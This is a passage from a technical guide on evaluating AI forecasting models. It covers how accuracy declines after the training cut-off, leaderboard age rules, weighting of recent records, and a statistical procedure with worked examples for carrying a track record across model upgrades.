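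Access to news reduced the decline but did not stop it. Most models' accuracy still declined somewhat even when they could read the article containing the answer. The researchers suggest that the models' understanding of the language and subjects of recent news was also out of date. However, the experiment's search was simple, returning five articles per question, and current systems do much more research. In spring 2026, Metaculus's bot using OpenAI's o3, then almost a year old, still came fourth among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself.

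None of these results measures calibration, but it is likely to change too. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), which studies an image classifier, notes that a well-calibrated model can lose its calibration when conditions no longer resemble those in training. For example, a forecasting model might have learned that a central bank changes its interest rate at one meeting in five. If the bank starts changing it at three meetings in five, the model's probabilities of a change will tend to be too low until it accounts for the new pattern.

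### What the leaderboards do about age

FutureEval's model leaderboard counts only a model's first year of forecasts. This limits how out of date a model's training data can become during the counted period, but the limit differs between models because the year starts at the first forecast rather than at the training cut-off. If one model makes its first forecast one month after its cut-off and another makes its first after eight months, their counted forecasts cover months 1 to 13 and months 8 to 20 after cut-off, respectively.

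According to Dominus, ForecastBench instead removes a model from its estimates of question difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cut-off. It does this because the method treats each forecaster's ability as constant. If an ageing model's scores got worse by 0.01, the method would attribute part of the decline to harder questions, and new models that answered the same questions would be rated too highly. The rule does not affect market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, because their difficulty comes from the market price.

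ForecastBench also makes new entries wait 50 days before they appear on the leaderboard, because, as Bastani and colleagues explain, a reliable estimate needs about that many days of forecasts. GPT-5, for example, first took part on August 31, 2025 and was due to appear on October 20. Rankings can still change after that. Dominus reports that, in the institute's analysis, the stability of rankings on market questions levels off at a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay there.

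A preliminary leaderboard shows an entry before the 50 days are up, once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission. By then, only forecasts with a horizon of about a week can have resolved, and they all depend on the events of the same few days. These results are useful for catching a badly broken system but are weak evidence about a small difference, although the Forecasting Research Institute considers the early rankings robust. The brief Google DeepMind lead that Good Judgment dismissed as noise was on this leaderboard.

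### A long record or a current one

A longer record contains more outcomes, but the oldest ones may poorly reflect the model's current performance. Suppose a model answers 50 independent questions a month, its Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and its expected score gets worse by 0.001 every month. The table shows how well the average score over different periods estimates the current expected score. The last column combines chance error and bias by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

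| Months counted | Standard error | Bias from old forecasts | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0283 | 0 | 0.0283 |
| 6 | 0.0115 | 0.0025 | 0.0118 |
| 12 | 0.0082 | 0.0055 | 0.0098 |
| 24 | 0.0058 | 0.0115 | 0.0129 |
| 36 | 0.0047 | 0.0175 | 0.0181 |

With these numbers, counting about a year of the track record works best. The best period is shorter if the model ages faster or answers more questions per month.

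Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, provide evidence for favoring recent results. They tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents, and predicted each model's accuracy in the next period. Using only the latest year's results reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. On the monthly data, using only the latest month reduced it by about a fifth compared with averaging all earlier months, and methods that also used the earlier trend did better still.

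These tests had thousands of examples or more, so a single month or year usually gave a fairly precise figure. A forecasting record with 50 questions a month is much noisier, so using only the latest month would be a mistake. A compromise is to reduce each forecast's weight gradually as it ages. If the weight halves every three months, a very long record of 50 questions a month has an effective sample size of about 435 questions.

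### A procedure for upgrading

A new model version does not have to start without a track record if the old version is still available. The steps below measure how the two versions differ and carry over as much of the old record as the evidence supports.

1. **Pin the version.** Request the exact dated version of the model, because a general product name may lead to a newer model without notice. Schröder and colleagues logged both the name they requested and the fixed version behind it. Paleka and colleagues say that the vast majority of developers do not change a version's weights after its release. The prompt, tools and settings need pinning separately.
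2. **Run both versions side by side on fresh questions.** Both should forecast at the same time, with access to the same information. If the prompt is changing as well, run each version with each prompt. These four combinations show whether the model, the prompt or the pairing of the two makes the difference.
3. **Score the paired difference.** Subtract one version's Brier score from the other's on each question and average the results, with a standard error that allows for related questions. Compare the reliability and resolution terms too, since they may have moved in opposite directions.
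4. **Refit any recalibration.** Fit a new curve to the new version's own forecasts, and test it on questions that were not used to fit it.
5. **Discount the old record.** Give it less weight if the new version's questions are of a different kind, or if the old version has aged since it built the record.

An old correction can make a new version's forecasts worse, so the fourth step matters even when the two versions look alike. Suppose the old version was overconfident and its correction curve turned 90% into 80%. If the new version is well calibrated at 90%, applying the old curve adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected Brier score of each of those forecasts.

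*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) measured a similar problem in language models that grade other models' answers. The study fitted a Platt scaling curve in one subject area and applied it in another, in 448 combinations. Applying the old curve made the Brier score worse in 55% of cases, and by 0.018 on average across all of them. A curve fitted in the new area improved the score by 0.118. The difference in accuracy between the two areas only weakly predicted whether the old curve would help, so similar accuracy is not a good reason to keep one. The study compared subject areas and not model versions. Its uncorrected confidence scores were very poor, with an average Brier score of 0.414, so a good forecasting model would gain much less from a refit.

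### A worked example

Suppose an old version has a Brier score of 0.120 on 400 questions, with a standard error of 0.010. Both versions then answer 100 fresh questions, and the new one is better by 0.015 on average, with a paired standard error of 0.006. The improvement is 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that it is real. The bridged estimate of the new version's score subtracts the improvement from the old record:

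bridged estimate = 0.120 − 0.015 = 0.105

standard error = √(0.010² + 0.006²) = 0.012

The squared standard errors can be added because the 400 old questions and the 100 shared ones are separate sets. If the new version's scores also have a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions, its 100 answers alone would give a standard error of 0.020. Without the old record, the new version would have to answer about 294 questions to match the bridged estimate's precision.

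The benefit shrinks as the new version answers more questions.

| Shared questions | Standard error from the new version alone | Standard error of the bridged estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 400 | 0.0100 | 0.0104 |

The bridged estimate can never be more precise than the old record, which has a standard error of 0.010. After about 364 shared questions, the new version's own record is more precise than the bridged estimate.

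The calculation assumes that the new version would also have been better by 0.015 on the 400 old questions. This can be wrong if the old and shared sets have different mixes of questions. Suppose the new version is better by 0.03 on questions about data series and no better on political ones. If half of the shared questions are about data series, the average improvement on that set is 0.015. If only a fifth of the old questions were about data series, the improvement on the old set would have been 0.006, and the bridged estimate should be 0.114. When the types are known, the analyst can avoid this error by calculating the difference for each type and weighting it by that type's share of the old set.

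Ageing can also break the assumption, making the new version look too good. If the old version built its record when it was new and its score has since worsened by 0.005, only 0.010 of the measured improvement comes from the upgrade. The new version would then have scored about 0.110 on the old questions, not 0.105.

An analyst can discount the old record by adding a term for how much the difference might vary between the two sets. If 0.010 is a reasonable guess for that term, the standard error of the bridged estimate becomes √(0.010² + 0.006² + 0.010²), or 0.015. The old record then stops being useful sooner, because the new version's own record becomes more precise than the bridged estimate after about 180 questions.

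The analyst can also combine the two estimates. Suppose the shared questions were a little harder and the new version scored 0.115 on them. The most precise weighted average puts about 64% of the weight on the bridged estimate of 0.105 and 36% on the direct score of 0.115. These weights account for both estimates using the new version's answers. The combined estimate is about 0.109, with a standard error of 0.013.

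Each further upgrade adds uncertainty. If every comparison between one version and the next has a standard error of 0.006, the estimate after five upgrades has a standard error of √(0.010² + 5 × 0.006²), or 0.017, even without a discount. After nine upgrades it is 0.021, slightly larger than the 0.020 from 100 fresh questions alone, so the earliest records in a long chain add very little to the estimate.

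### Why the new version should not answer the old questions

The new version's score on the 400 old questions could be misleading, even though using them seems simpler because their outcomes are already known. The developer may have trained the new version on text written after those questions resolved, so its answers could reproduce outcomes that the old version had to forecast.

Memorizing even a small share of the outcomes is enough to distort the comparison. Suppose the new version forecasts exactly as well as the old one, with an expected score of 0.120, but has memorized the outcomes of 10% of the questions and answers those perfectly. Its score will be 0.108, an apparent improvement of 0.012, which is close to the 0.015 in the worked example.

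Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to pretend not to know the outcomes still differed by 52% in Brier score from models that did not know them. Removing only the questions whose outcomes the new version can state is not enough either, because that version may have read about later events that make an outcome likely.

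The old version can answer new questions without this risk, as long as both versions forecast before the outcomes are known. Developers eventually withdraw old versions, so the side-by-side test has to start while both are available. If the old version is already gone, a third model that answered both the old and the new questions at the time can link the two records. The estimate then depends on two paired comparisons instead of one, and it assumes that the third model did not become less accurate between them as its training data went out of date.
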